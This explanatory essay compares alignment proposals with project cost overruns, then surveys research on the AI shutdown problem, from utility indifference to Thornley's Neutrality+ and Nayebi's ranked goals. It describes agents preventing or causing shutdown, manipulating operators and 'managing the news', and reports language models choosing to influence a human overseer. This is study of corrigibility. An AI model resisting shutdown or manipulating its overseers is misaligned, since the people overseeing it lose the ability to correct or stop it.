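# Whether alignment proposals have grown harder as they were worked out in detail

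## Project overruns, and how to tell whether a plan on paper has grown harder

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want. An alignment proposal is a method for achieving this, written down in enough detail that other people can ask whether it would work. Four of them have a written record long enough to follow over several years. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing someone from pressing its shutdown button. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person helped by copies of the current model, then repeats the process with the new model. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge decides who wins. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report, and the proposals are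 the many attempted solutions. Iterated amplification and debate are both forms of scalable oversight, which covers ways to help people or weaker AI systems judge work that they could not judge unaided.

Researchers began working out these proposals before the systems they had in mind existed, because they might not be able to learn from failure the way engineers normally do. When a program crashes, someone reads the error message and fixes it. That works when people notice the failure and survive it, and alignment researchers worry most about cases where one of those conditions doesn't hold. If a system does work that its overseers cannot check, it can produce bad work that looks good, and their approval then trains it to produce more of the same. If a system resists correction, there may be no second attempt. Working on paper also lets a researcher construct a counterexample, meaning a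 described situation in which a proposal, followed exactly, gives a bad result, years before anyone could build the system. Some researchers go further and hold proposals to a worst-case standard, under which a proposal must work in every situation where someone can plausibly describe it failing.

Large projects usually cost more and take longer than their planners expected, and much of the trouble appears as the planners fill in the details. If alignment proposals follow the same pattern, the first published sketch of one is like an early cost estimate for a railway or refinery, and readers should expect the proposal to be a good deal harder to carry out than the sketch suggests. How far the comparison holds depends on why projects overrun.

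### Why people underestimate their own projects

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American military that appeared as a journal article in 1979. They defined it as the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own project even when one knows that similar projects overran. They thought wishful thinking explained some of it, but people also underestimate when they stand to lose by doing so.

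Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster can use: the particulars of the case (who will do what, in which order, with which materials) and the record of how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from the particulars the "internal approach" and forecasting from the record the "external approach". Later writers called them the inside view and the outside view. People rely heavily on the inside view, even when they know little about the case and a good record of similar cases is available.

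The inside view errs towards optimism because people underestimate how small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose there are ten such risks, each independent and with a 5 percent chance of occurring. Each is too unlikely to worry a planner, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding some slack to the schedule rarely helps enough, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

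Good measurements of the bias came later. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and the true gap was wider because the second figure leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted. The researchers also asked for a date assuming that everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only about half of the students finished within the time they gave.

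Two further details matter for judging alignment proposals. First, students who expected to take longer than the others generally did (r = 0.77 between predicted and actual times), so a biased forecast can still rank projects well. Second, asking for pessimism reduced the bias but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The typical miss was about 23 days with or without that request. In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when they had people connect their past experience to the prediction at hand, and reversed when people predicted someone else's completion time. Without such prompting, people tended to explain their earlier delays by outside causes that would not recur, which made them seem irrelevant to the new task.

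### Forecasting from similar projects

The standard figures on cost overruns in big construction projects come from the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, who has collected them for decades. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and final costs for 258 transport projects. Roughly nine in ten overran, and final costs exceeded the forecast by 28 percent on average. The average overrun was about 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. They doubted that honest error could explain why overruns were so much more common than underruns, and argued that promoters often understate costs to get a project approved. That motive is weaker in research, where people compete for funding and attention but nobody bids for a contract by promising that a proposal will work.

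Better management tools have not cured the problem. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy*, which comes from a professional body for project managers, reports on a large sample of public and private projects, many of which still underperformed despite growing expertise and wider use of such tools. A different remedy is to take the outside view deliberately, and the logic of doing so is already in Kahneman and Tversky. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds out how they turned out, makes an intuitive estimate for the project at hand, judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average accordingly. In the simplest version:

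corrected forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and past outcomes. Suppose similar projects took 20 months on average and a team expects to need 10. If r is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 14 months. If such estimates have had no predictive value, r is zero and the team should expect 20 months, however good its plan looks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, gave the same advice more bluntly in his essay *Planning Fallacy*. He wrote that a forecast based on similar projects will sound hideously long and will ignore everything special about the case, and that the reader should believe it anyway. The advice applies only when the new project resembles the old ones.

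That condition is a serious problem here, because nobody has ever finished aligning an AI system much more capable than its overseers, so there are no completed cases to average. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have almost no reference class, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing projects by the percentage each went over budget. This may work even for development projects in different technologies whose costs can't be compared, because the overrun reflects how realistic the planning was, and planners are much alike everywhere. Similarly, a refinery and an AI training method have no common unit of cost, but it still makes sense to ask what fraction of the first claims for each held up under closer work.

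### First-of-a-kind plants

The closest match among engineering records is probably *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study of chemical and energy plants that used new technology. RAND, an American research institute, carried it out under contract to the Department of Energy. An earlier review from the same project, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), had linked estimating errors across several kinds of system to how fully planners had defined the system, how much its scope changed, and how new the technology was. The 1981 study quantified these links for process plants, using 106 cost estimates made at different stages of design for 40 plants. The estimates came from confidential records supplied by 34 firms.

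The team then removed the effects of events the estimators could not have foreseen, such as inflation, strikes, bad weather and regulations introduced after the estimate. They also corrected for changes in what a plant was supposed to produce. The table shows each estimate as a percentage of the final cost after these adjustments.

| Stage of the estimate | Number of estimates | Range the industry expected | Average found | One standard deviation either side |
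|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (during research and development) | 7 | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| 1 | 18 | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| 2 | 30 | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| 3 | 27 | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| 4 (detailed engineering complete) | 24 | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

The industry's early estimates were rough and far too low, at about half the final cost, though the exact figure is uncertain because the earliest group contains only seven estimates. The industry had expected them to be rough but right on average. Firms tended to blame outside events, which by the team's estimate accounted for only about a quarter of the total shortfall.

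What explained the rest was mostly ignorance, of two kinds. One was ignorance of the process, which the team measured mainly by the share of the estimated cost that lay in technology without commercial use behind it. The other was ignorance of the project: whether anyone had surveyed the site, worked out the environmental requirements or done much engineering. They combined these into a definition index running from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (hardly defined at all). Their final equation for the ratio of estimated to actual cost was, with rounded coefficients:

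ratio = 1.12 − 0.0030 × (percent of cost in unproven technology) − 0.021 × (trouble with impurities, 0 to 5) − 0.011 × (number of process steps) + 0.0011 × (percent of checklist items in the estimate) − d × (definition index)

The last coefficient, d, is 0.040 for a process already demonstrated at or near commercial scale and 0.064 for one still in research and development. Vagueness about the project therefore worsens the ratio about 1.6 times as much when the technology is immature. The equation accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the ratio.

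For a plant with average values on the other four measures, a definition index of 7 and a process still in the laboratory, the equation gives a ratio of about 0.52, so the final cost will be nearly double the estimate. Once someone has demonstrated the process and the index has come down to 2, the ratio is about 0.88. The plant itself may well be the same. The engineers have just found out that it needs an extra clean-up step, or a more expensive alloy for a vessel that runs hotter than they assumed. Merrow and colleagues point out that an early estimator cannot price such items because they are not yet on any drawing.

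Estimates for a pioneer plant rise as people discover costs that were there all along. An alignment proposal that collects problems over ten years may likewise have been that hard when it was published, with people now seeing more of the difficulty. The table also shows that estimates closed most of the gap in the early stages and that later corrections were small. But the fully engineered estimates were still 7 percent low on average, and by the equation, a plant made up entirely of unproven technology would lose about 30 points from its ratio however well defined the project was. Alignment proposals would rate poorly on both scales because they have little precedent and, at first publication, very little definition.

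The comparison with alignment proposals is limited because the sample includes plants that firms finished but not designs they abandoned. Its cost figures therefore measure how wrong the estimates were for plants that could be built, not the chance that a design is unworkable, which is the main worry for alignment proposals. The team's figures on plant output are somewhat more relevant to that worry. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 failed to reach 85 percent of their design capacity in the second half-year of operation, and nearly a quarter produced less than half of it. The cost equation's fit is also measured on the plants the team used to derive it, and the team warned other firms against taking its coefficients literally.

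Detail helps an estimate when it adds information about the real plant. They wrote that a painstaking estimate based on uncertain characteristics is no more reliable than a quick one, and that people are more likely to believe it.

### When listing the parts changes the estimate

Psychologists have tested whether simply listing the parts of a task changes people's estimates of how long it will take. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for gave longer estimates than those who answered straight away. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014) explain the reasoning behind the test in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*. They write that people do not break a complicated task into enough parts on their own, so prompting them to do so brings neglected parts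 to mind. If this is right, working a plan out in detail reduces the planning fallacy, and the more pessimistic estimate that results is more accurate.

The effect is real, but it depends a good deal on which parts people list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students to estimate how long a formatting job would take. Students who read that the job included adding italics and boldface gave shorter estimates than students who got no such reminder. Those who read that it included inserting phonetic symbols, which is fiddly, gave the longest estimates, although only the comparisons with the italics group were statistically significant. In another experiment, the students imagined getting ready for a date. They gave longer estimates when the description mentioned an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned the last step, putting on the outfit they had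 chosen. Mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

Other results are mixed too. *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) reviews the earlier experiments and finds that listing parts generally lengthened estimates, but it also cites two studies, from 1997 and 2004, that found no effect. Both are too early to count as failed replications of Kruger and Evans. *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (Huang, 2021) is closer to a failed replication. It surveyed online workers and found that breaking up a to-do list did not reduce the bias, but it appeared in a little-known journal and deserves little weight by itself. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that listing parts lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty comes from chance events rather than lack of knowledge. This is only one poster, but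 if the result held up, it would matter here because doubts about an alignment proposal come almost entirely from lack of knowledge.

The experiments also raise the possibility that estimating a task in detail can make the total too high. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then estimate how long each had taken and how long the whole session had lasted. The separate estimates added up to more than the true total, while the estimate for the whole session was too low. People tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so splitting a task into parts raises the total even if nobody has learned anything new about the task. These were judgements of past durations, not forecasts. But the paper also cites work on forecasts by Forsyth and Burt, who found in 2008 that adding up estimates for the parts reduced underestimation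 where people were prone to it and caused overestimation where they were not.

So a proposal that looks worse after people have worked it out may have looked too good before or, in principle, may look too bad now. The answer depends on whether the added details were hard parts that the first sketch had missed, which can't be determined from the number of pages of analysis.

### Four yardsticks for a proposal without a budget

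We can measure a plant's overrun by its final cost and a thesis's by its submission date. An alignment proposal has neither, so "harder" has to be defined another way. Four things in the written record can substitute for these measures, though each can mislead in a different way.

Known failures, which include counterexamples people have described and failures found in experiments, are the most visible sign of difficulty. Their total number is a poor measure, because one fatal counterexample matters more than a dozen that a small change would fix, and because the total depends on how hard people have looked. The number of serious failures that remain unrepaired is more useful.

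Repairing a proposal usually means adding an assumption, such as that the judge in a debate makes errors only at random, or that a model has not planned its behaviour around the training process. These assumptions accumulate like the delays to the building. Five independent assumptions that each have a 90 percent chance of being true have only a 59 percent chance of all being true. Some assumptions are so mild that they barely lower the odds, while others come close to assuming that the problem is already solved. An assumption that first appears in print in the fifth year may also have been necessary from the start, as the more expensive alloy was. Writing it down then makes the proposal clearer and raises the reader's estimate of the difficulty, but the difficulty itself has not changed.

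The range of problems a proposal still covers also matters, because planners can hide an overrun by delivering less. The RAND team therefore adjusted their figures whenever a plant's intended output had changed. The Sydney Opera House is a notorious example. Buehler and colleagues recount that planners in 1957 expected to complete it early in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. An alignment method has shrunk in the same way if it was first advertised for any question that a person could answer with unlimited help and was later defended only for questions with a certain structure, even if every theorem about it is now firmer. Such narrowing can be good science, but it becomes misleading when people keep citing the narrower result in support of the original ambition.

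The last yardstick is the chance of success that a proposal's own authors give. It is the closest of the yardsticks to an ordinary forecast, and the thesis study gives some reason to take it seriously, since the forecasts there ranked the students well despite a strong bias. It is also the scarcest, because many authors never state a number. When they do, they may mean the chance that the idea will lead to useful research, that some later version will work, or that it will work in the worst case, so two numbers are comparable only if they refer to the same event.

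These measures may not all change in the same direction. A proposal might acquire a dozen counterexamples and lose half its scope, yet its authors could be more confident than before because they can prove what remains. Deciding whether it has grown harder or easier overall then requires judging what it was for. Lost scope matters a lot if the aim was a method that developers could rely on for any system, but much less if the aim was to learn where the difficulty lies.

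### Three readings of a worsening record

If a proposal gets worse on most of these measures over ten years, at least three explanations would fit, and how we should judge the next proposal depends on which is right.

People who cite the planning fallacy have the biased optimism explanation in mind. Researchers took the inside view, saw a path to success, and gave too little weight to what could block it. If this explanation is right, readers should assume that a newly published proposal is harder than it looks, even before anyone has found anything wrong with it, just as a sensible manager at one of RAND's firms would have doubled an estimate made during research and development.

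A more forgiving explanation is ordinary learning, in which a reasonable first estimate turns out wrong because nobody had the facts yet. If estimates are fair, their errors fall on both sides, so over many proposals the pleasant surprises roughly balance the unpleasant ones. A forecaster who can tell that next year's number will be lower should lower this year's. One disappointing proposal is therefore no evidence of bias, and four are only weak evidence. The pioneer plants fail this test badly, because their early estimates were low on average by a wide margin. Whether alignment proposals fail it depends on how many of them got better, and improvements are easy to miss because a published refutation attracts more notice than an objection that somebody quietly dropped.

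The remaining possibility is that people were looking only for failures. Under a worst-case standard, researchers spend their days inventing situations in which the current proposal breaks, and Paul Christiano, the originator of iterated amplification, has worked largely in this way. The resulting list of failures can only grow. Its length depends on how hard people searched as well as on how good the proposal is, so a method with thirty known failures after a decade of attack may be more promising than one with two after a weekend. RAND's estimators, by contrast, were trying to get the cost right, and they would have included an item that turned out cheaper than expected in their next estimate.

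The yardsticks can help separate these explanations. If people were looking only for failures, the list of counterexamples should grow while the authors' stated chances hold fairly steady, since they expected counterexamples and had presumably allowed for them. If the authors began with a bias, their stated chances should fall too, and for most proposals. If this was ordinary learning, some proposals should end up better than they started on at least one measure, with a repair that took little work or a result broader than the original claim.

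The timing of problems is another clue. Most of the bad news about pioneer plants came early, as engineers replaced guesses with drawings. If an alignment proposal follows the same pattern, serious new problems should become rarer even while people keep working on it. If they become rarer only because researchers have moved on to something else, the decline is very little evidence about the proposal.

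## Utility indifference: making an agent neutral about its shutdown button

Utility indifference is the oldest of the four proposals, and its core is one line of algebra, so readers can check where it fails. It addresses the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, does nothing to make a press more or less likely, and otherwise does its job well. Shutdown is the most basic part of corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down.

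The problem arises because the agent maximises a utility function, which represents the designers' goal by giving every possible outcome a number. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected number, and saying that it "prefers" or "refuses" something means no more than that. Suppose an agent runs a factory and its utility is the number of cars it builds. After a shutdown it builds none. If it can make a shutdown much less likely by building one fewer car, it will do so, because it can then expect to build more cars overall. Almost any goal gives the same result, and the agent needs no fear of death. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that the same reasoning applies to changes of goal. An agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal still rates the switch badly, because it judges the switch by its current goal.

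An agent penalised for manipulation would still gain by influencing its operators, so it would search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its goal would solve the problem. Their example is an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers plan to voice their dissatisfaction if it misbehaves. The agent would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

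### Armstrong's correction

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed removing an AI's incentive to prevent its own shutdown. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. But if it counted its own destruction as no worse than successful defection, it would leave the detonator alone when it defected, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to go wrong. The direct way to arrange this is to give destruction the same utility as defection. That requires knowing what the AI gains by defecting, and anyone who knew that would remove the gain instead.

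His method works without that knowledge. It uses an event X with two outcomes, one of which sets off the explosives, and groups possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, it adjusts the utility of every world where the explosives go off by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where they don't. This makes the two averages equal, so shifting probability from one outcome to the other doesn't change the agent's expected utility.

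Armstrong warned in the note that an AI might have to divide zero by zero if it learned that one outcome of X was impossible. This was one reason he wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. He also expected a self-improving AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but said this was not automatically true. In a post on the same idea, *ai indifference through utility manipulation*, he compared his method with making the AI believe that the bad outcome could not happen. He disliked this because the AI would hold a false belief and might work out who had put it there.

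### A button, two actions and a balancing term

Five years later Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, put the idea into a smaller model and demanded more of it. They wanted a utility function that would:

- make the agent shut down after a press
- give it no reason to prevent a press
- give it no reason to cause one
- make it build other agents, including its own successors, only if those obey shutdown commands too
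- otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

In the model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action. The programmers supply a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues admit that U_S is hard to write. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it immediately let go of the controls of its machinery.

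The simplest combination uses U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. It fails because the two functions have no common scale. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will act to prevent a press, and if it scores too high, the agent will act to cause one, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that its operators press the button. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this with a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button that turns this into a loss of 2, and it always earns 1 for each electric car. It can divert a tenth of its production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power, and with enough power the button was never pressed. Holtman then varied what electric cars earned after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when they earned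 less than 2, for an earlier press when they earned more than 2, and not at all when they earned exactly 2.

Nobody can set such a balance by hand in advance, because the values change as the agent works. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has a new reason to stay on. Soares and colleagues therefore have the agent compute the balance itself. For a given first action, let V_N be the expected normal utility if no press follows, and V_S the expected shutdown utility if one does, with the agent choosing its best second action in each case. The combined utility is:

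- without a press: U_N
- after a press: U_S + V_N − V_S

If p is the chance of a press, the expected value of the first action is:

(1 − p) × V_N + p × (V_S + V_N − V_S) = V_N

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent will not give up any V_N to change it. The correction also doesn't depend on the second action, so after a press the agent still does whatever maximizes U_S, which is to shut down.

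### What the correction cancels

The same algebra removes any reason for the agent to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose the agent can spend effort making sure it could stop safely. This preparation lowers V_N from 10 to 9 and raises V_S from 2 to 6, and the button is 99 percent likely to be pressed.

| First action | V_N | V_S | Expected value without the correction | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
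| Skip the preparation | 10 | 2 | 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08 | 10 |
| Prepare | 9 | 6 | 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.03 | 9 |

With the correction, the agent refuses to prepare. Preparing makes a shutdown go better by 4, but it reduces the agent's compensation after a press from 8 to 3, which more than cancels the improvement. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will refuse no matter how little utility preparing sacrifices or how much it would improve a shutdown. Before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if it had the normal goal and were certain there would be no press, even though Armstrong had chosen not to install that belief.

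Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If code that halts the machines safely takes even a moment longer to write, the agent leaves it out. The agent gives no weight to whether its button works or whether the agents it builds will obey it, and for a self-modifying system that may be as bad as opposing the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on the proposal, includes preserving the switch through self-modification in the problem from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an agent might find another, slightly profitable use for the button's parts. Soares and colleagues say that a version Armstrong was then preparing avoided this neglect, though it too made the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

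They also trace the neglect to their own requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a normal maximiser until its button is pressed cannot also give up normal utility to stay stoppable, so somebody has to decide how much it should give up. Requiring it to stay stoppable above all else is not a solution, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

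### Managing the news

The correction has a stranger fault, which comes from the words "if no press follows" in the definition of V_N. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent's normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, V_N is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so V_N is 10, and by the formula that is also the expected value of building the arm. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't change the odds of heads.

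Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent could take a wild gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed in all but the best outcome. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment so that people would press the button for it. It would also have reason to change its operators' behavior if they were likely to shut it down after what it regards as good news. So the correction does not meet the requirements about causing and preventing a press, even though the agent would give up nothing merely to change the chance of one.

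The fault resembles a standard complaint about evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but leave the details to later work. The natural causal version replaces "the expected utility given that no press follows" with "the expected utility if something had blocked the press and changed nothing else". Blocking the press does not change how the coin lands, so V_N is 5 with or without the arm, and the agent won't build the arm if doing so lowers its utility at all. However, this version does not make the agent carry out the neglected preparation. With the press blocked, V_N is still 10 without the preparation and 9 with it, so the agent still refuses. Soares and colleagues expected this, and wrote that the neglect looked harder to fix because compensation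 is central to the method.

Armstrong's quantum measurement avoided this fault because its outcome was independent of everything before it, so it could not be made to depend on a coin toss. A shutdown button lacks this protection because people decide whether to press it based on earlier events.

### Repairs that kept the correction

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, worked out several versions of the counterfactual idea. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands only to adults, but it later earns rewards for selling drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. One fix bases the drink reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can't influence what would have happened in that case, so they call the event "unriggable".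 But someone must specify a sensible default policy, and the reward depends on a hypothetical decision rather than the one people actually make. This makes the method a poor fit for a shutdown button, which is meant to give people control in the real world.

Their other solution keeps the human decision but bases the reward on stand-ins for it, such as the random one percent of customers whose cards a human checks anyway. The designer has to find stand-ins that the agent cannot influence and can never rule out, and these might be scarce when the agent is persuasive and the operator is human.

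For agents that must switch goals partway, they use a corrective reward of the same form as V_N − V_S, and note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest subtracting (1 − ε) × V_S instead of V_S, for some small ε. Applied to the button, this makes the expected value V_N + p × ε × V_S, so the agent cares a little about shutting down well. In the example above, it would make the preparation only if ε exceeded about 0.25. An ε that large would also give it a noticeable reason to press its own button, since it gains ε × V_S whenever a press occurs. Raising ε therefore reduces the agent's neglect of shutdown but increases its incentive to press the button.

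Holtman's result is the most optimistic in this line of work. He describes a safety layer for utility maximisers of any capability and gives proofs that it meets all five requirements in a large set of "non-hostile universes". If the proofs hold, the neglect that Soares and colleagues thought central to the method was not fatal to every version of it. However, the simulated agent knows its universe perfectly and has nothing to learn, and a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. In the 2020 revision, Holtman also mentions follow-up work with a case in which an agent meets every listed requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list was apparently incomplete.

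Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which the original method is safe. The main condition is that an agent that plans as if no shutdown instruction will come must still leave the human alert and able to switch everything off, including any agents it has built. The agent must also give some probability to every instruction the human might send, and it must lose nothing by being cautious. Utility indifference then gives a weak form of the desired obedience. But the main condition assumes that most of the problems that worried Soares and colleagues do not arise.

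### Why the incentive is hard to remove

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems suggesting that the trouble lay in maximising agents generally rather than in the formula. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the conditions of one of them. The agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available, and they are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect, doesn't mind how probability is split between prospects it rates equally, and plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. It cares about tampering with the button only for the consequences. If such an agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, it will reliably act to prevent the press, and if it prefers the reverse, it will cause one.

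Thorstad doubts that this shows much about catastrophes. He argues that an agent asked to shut down should treat the request as evidence that carrying on might do more harm than it had estimated. An agent that cares about human wishes would also distinguish tampering after a request from tampering without one. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. This is a fair point about agents whose goals are roughly right, but it has less force against the case for a shutdown method. People want one as a backstop for agents whose goals are wrong, and Armstrong wanted a method that works without knowing the agent's goals at all.

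Thorstad has a stronger case against Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training and take any reward function that favours shutting down there. They then swap the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new function favours staying on. Both functions fit the training data equally well, so if training is equally likely to produce either, many agents will avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that training is not equally likely to produce either. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino one, and current models apply what they have learned to new cases in much the same way.

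### Replacing the tie with a gap

Thornley's own proposal drops an assumption common to the theorems, that the agent can rank any two outcomes. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events with the same time until shutdown. When the times differ, it has no preference and picks at random. It still has no preference if one of these options improves slightly. Under utility indifference, the same improvement would break the tie between the options, which is why the correction needs constant recalculation.

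Real choices involve uncertainty about when shutdown will come. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent would make these choices by a rule called Neutrality+. The rule adds up an option's expected utility for each possible length, without weighting by how probable each length is. The agent therefore gains nothing by using resources to make one length more likely. In the earlier example, if a press means a short run and no press a long one, and both utilities are on the same scale, skipping the preparation scores 10 + 2 = 12 and preparing scores 9 + 6 = 15, so the agent prepares. As with utility indifference, the agent ignores how likely a press is, but it now takes into account what happens after one. The rule covers only choices between options that leave the same set of lengths possible.

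The proposal comes with a training method, which most of its rivals lack. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and the reward for a coin of value c is:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the round, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In round three, the reward is 0.9 times c/m for a long run and about 1.11 times c/m for a short one. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, it does best by randomising between lengths and collecting as much as possible within each. Thornley and colleagues proved this and found that simple agents in grid-shaped worlds learned to do it.

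*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to layouts the agents had not seen. It measured usefulness as the share of available coins collected for the chosen length, and neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices. With one standard algorithm, ordinary agents scored 0.67 for usefulness and zero for neutrality, while agents with the new reward scored 0.74 and 0.75, respectively. A small language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar worlds scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.97 for neutrality. A later summary, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds two larger language models.

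Cullen and colleagues' most direct test of shutdown is less encouraging. In 100 prompts, a language model could either influence a human overseer, which brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, or take an option that gave more reward for any given length and kept oversight intact. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time and the retrained one 47 percent. The drop is large, but 47 percent is close to chance, and a model that followed Neutrality+ should almost never have chosen influence. The training seems to have taught the model to randomise, but not yet to follow the rule that randomising is supposed to lead to. They leave a proper test of that step to future work.

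Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much usefulness even if it works. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown, and a longer run yields more coins. The neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. It still gets a perfect usefulness score because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. He likens this to someone who reasons that they would be richer for not paying tax whether or not they were jailed, and forgets that not paying gets people jailed. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of "useful". They expect agents that follow Neutrality+ to work about as well as people who are certain they can't change their chance of dying, but have not tested this.

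### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the agent's goals. He proves that no single fixed reward can meet all five requirements in every environment where shutdown gives zero reward, the agent can tamper with its own reward, and some catastrophes score well. His agent instead has five utility functions. From most to least important, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

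Nayebi's setting is a version of the off-switch game, in which an AI may act, shut itself down, or wait for a person who can switch it off. In the original game, the AI has a reason to wait because it is uncertain what the person wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that this reason is fragile when each side has private information, since giving either side more private information can increase or reduce how often the AI waits. Nayebi's agent always waits, because its top-ranked utility function rewards waiting. He proves that in a single round the agent meets every requirement except the one about building other agents, which doesn't arise there. Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that build other agents, and bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned its utility functions imperfectly.

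Nayebi still adds the five functions into one number, so his proposal escapes the impossibility result through what the added terms reward. Someone has to get those terms right, and even the one-round bound requires the learned utility to be close to the true one in every possible history, including histories unlike anything in training. This is arguably where most of the alignment problem lies, though Nayebi regards it as ordinary machine-learning work. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by a hacker will ever stop being corrigible, though checks over a limited time remain feasible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ranked goals with incomplete preferences and treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person.

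### Shutdown requests in current models

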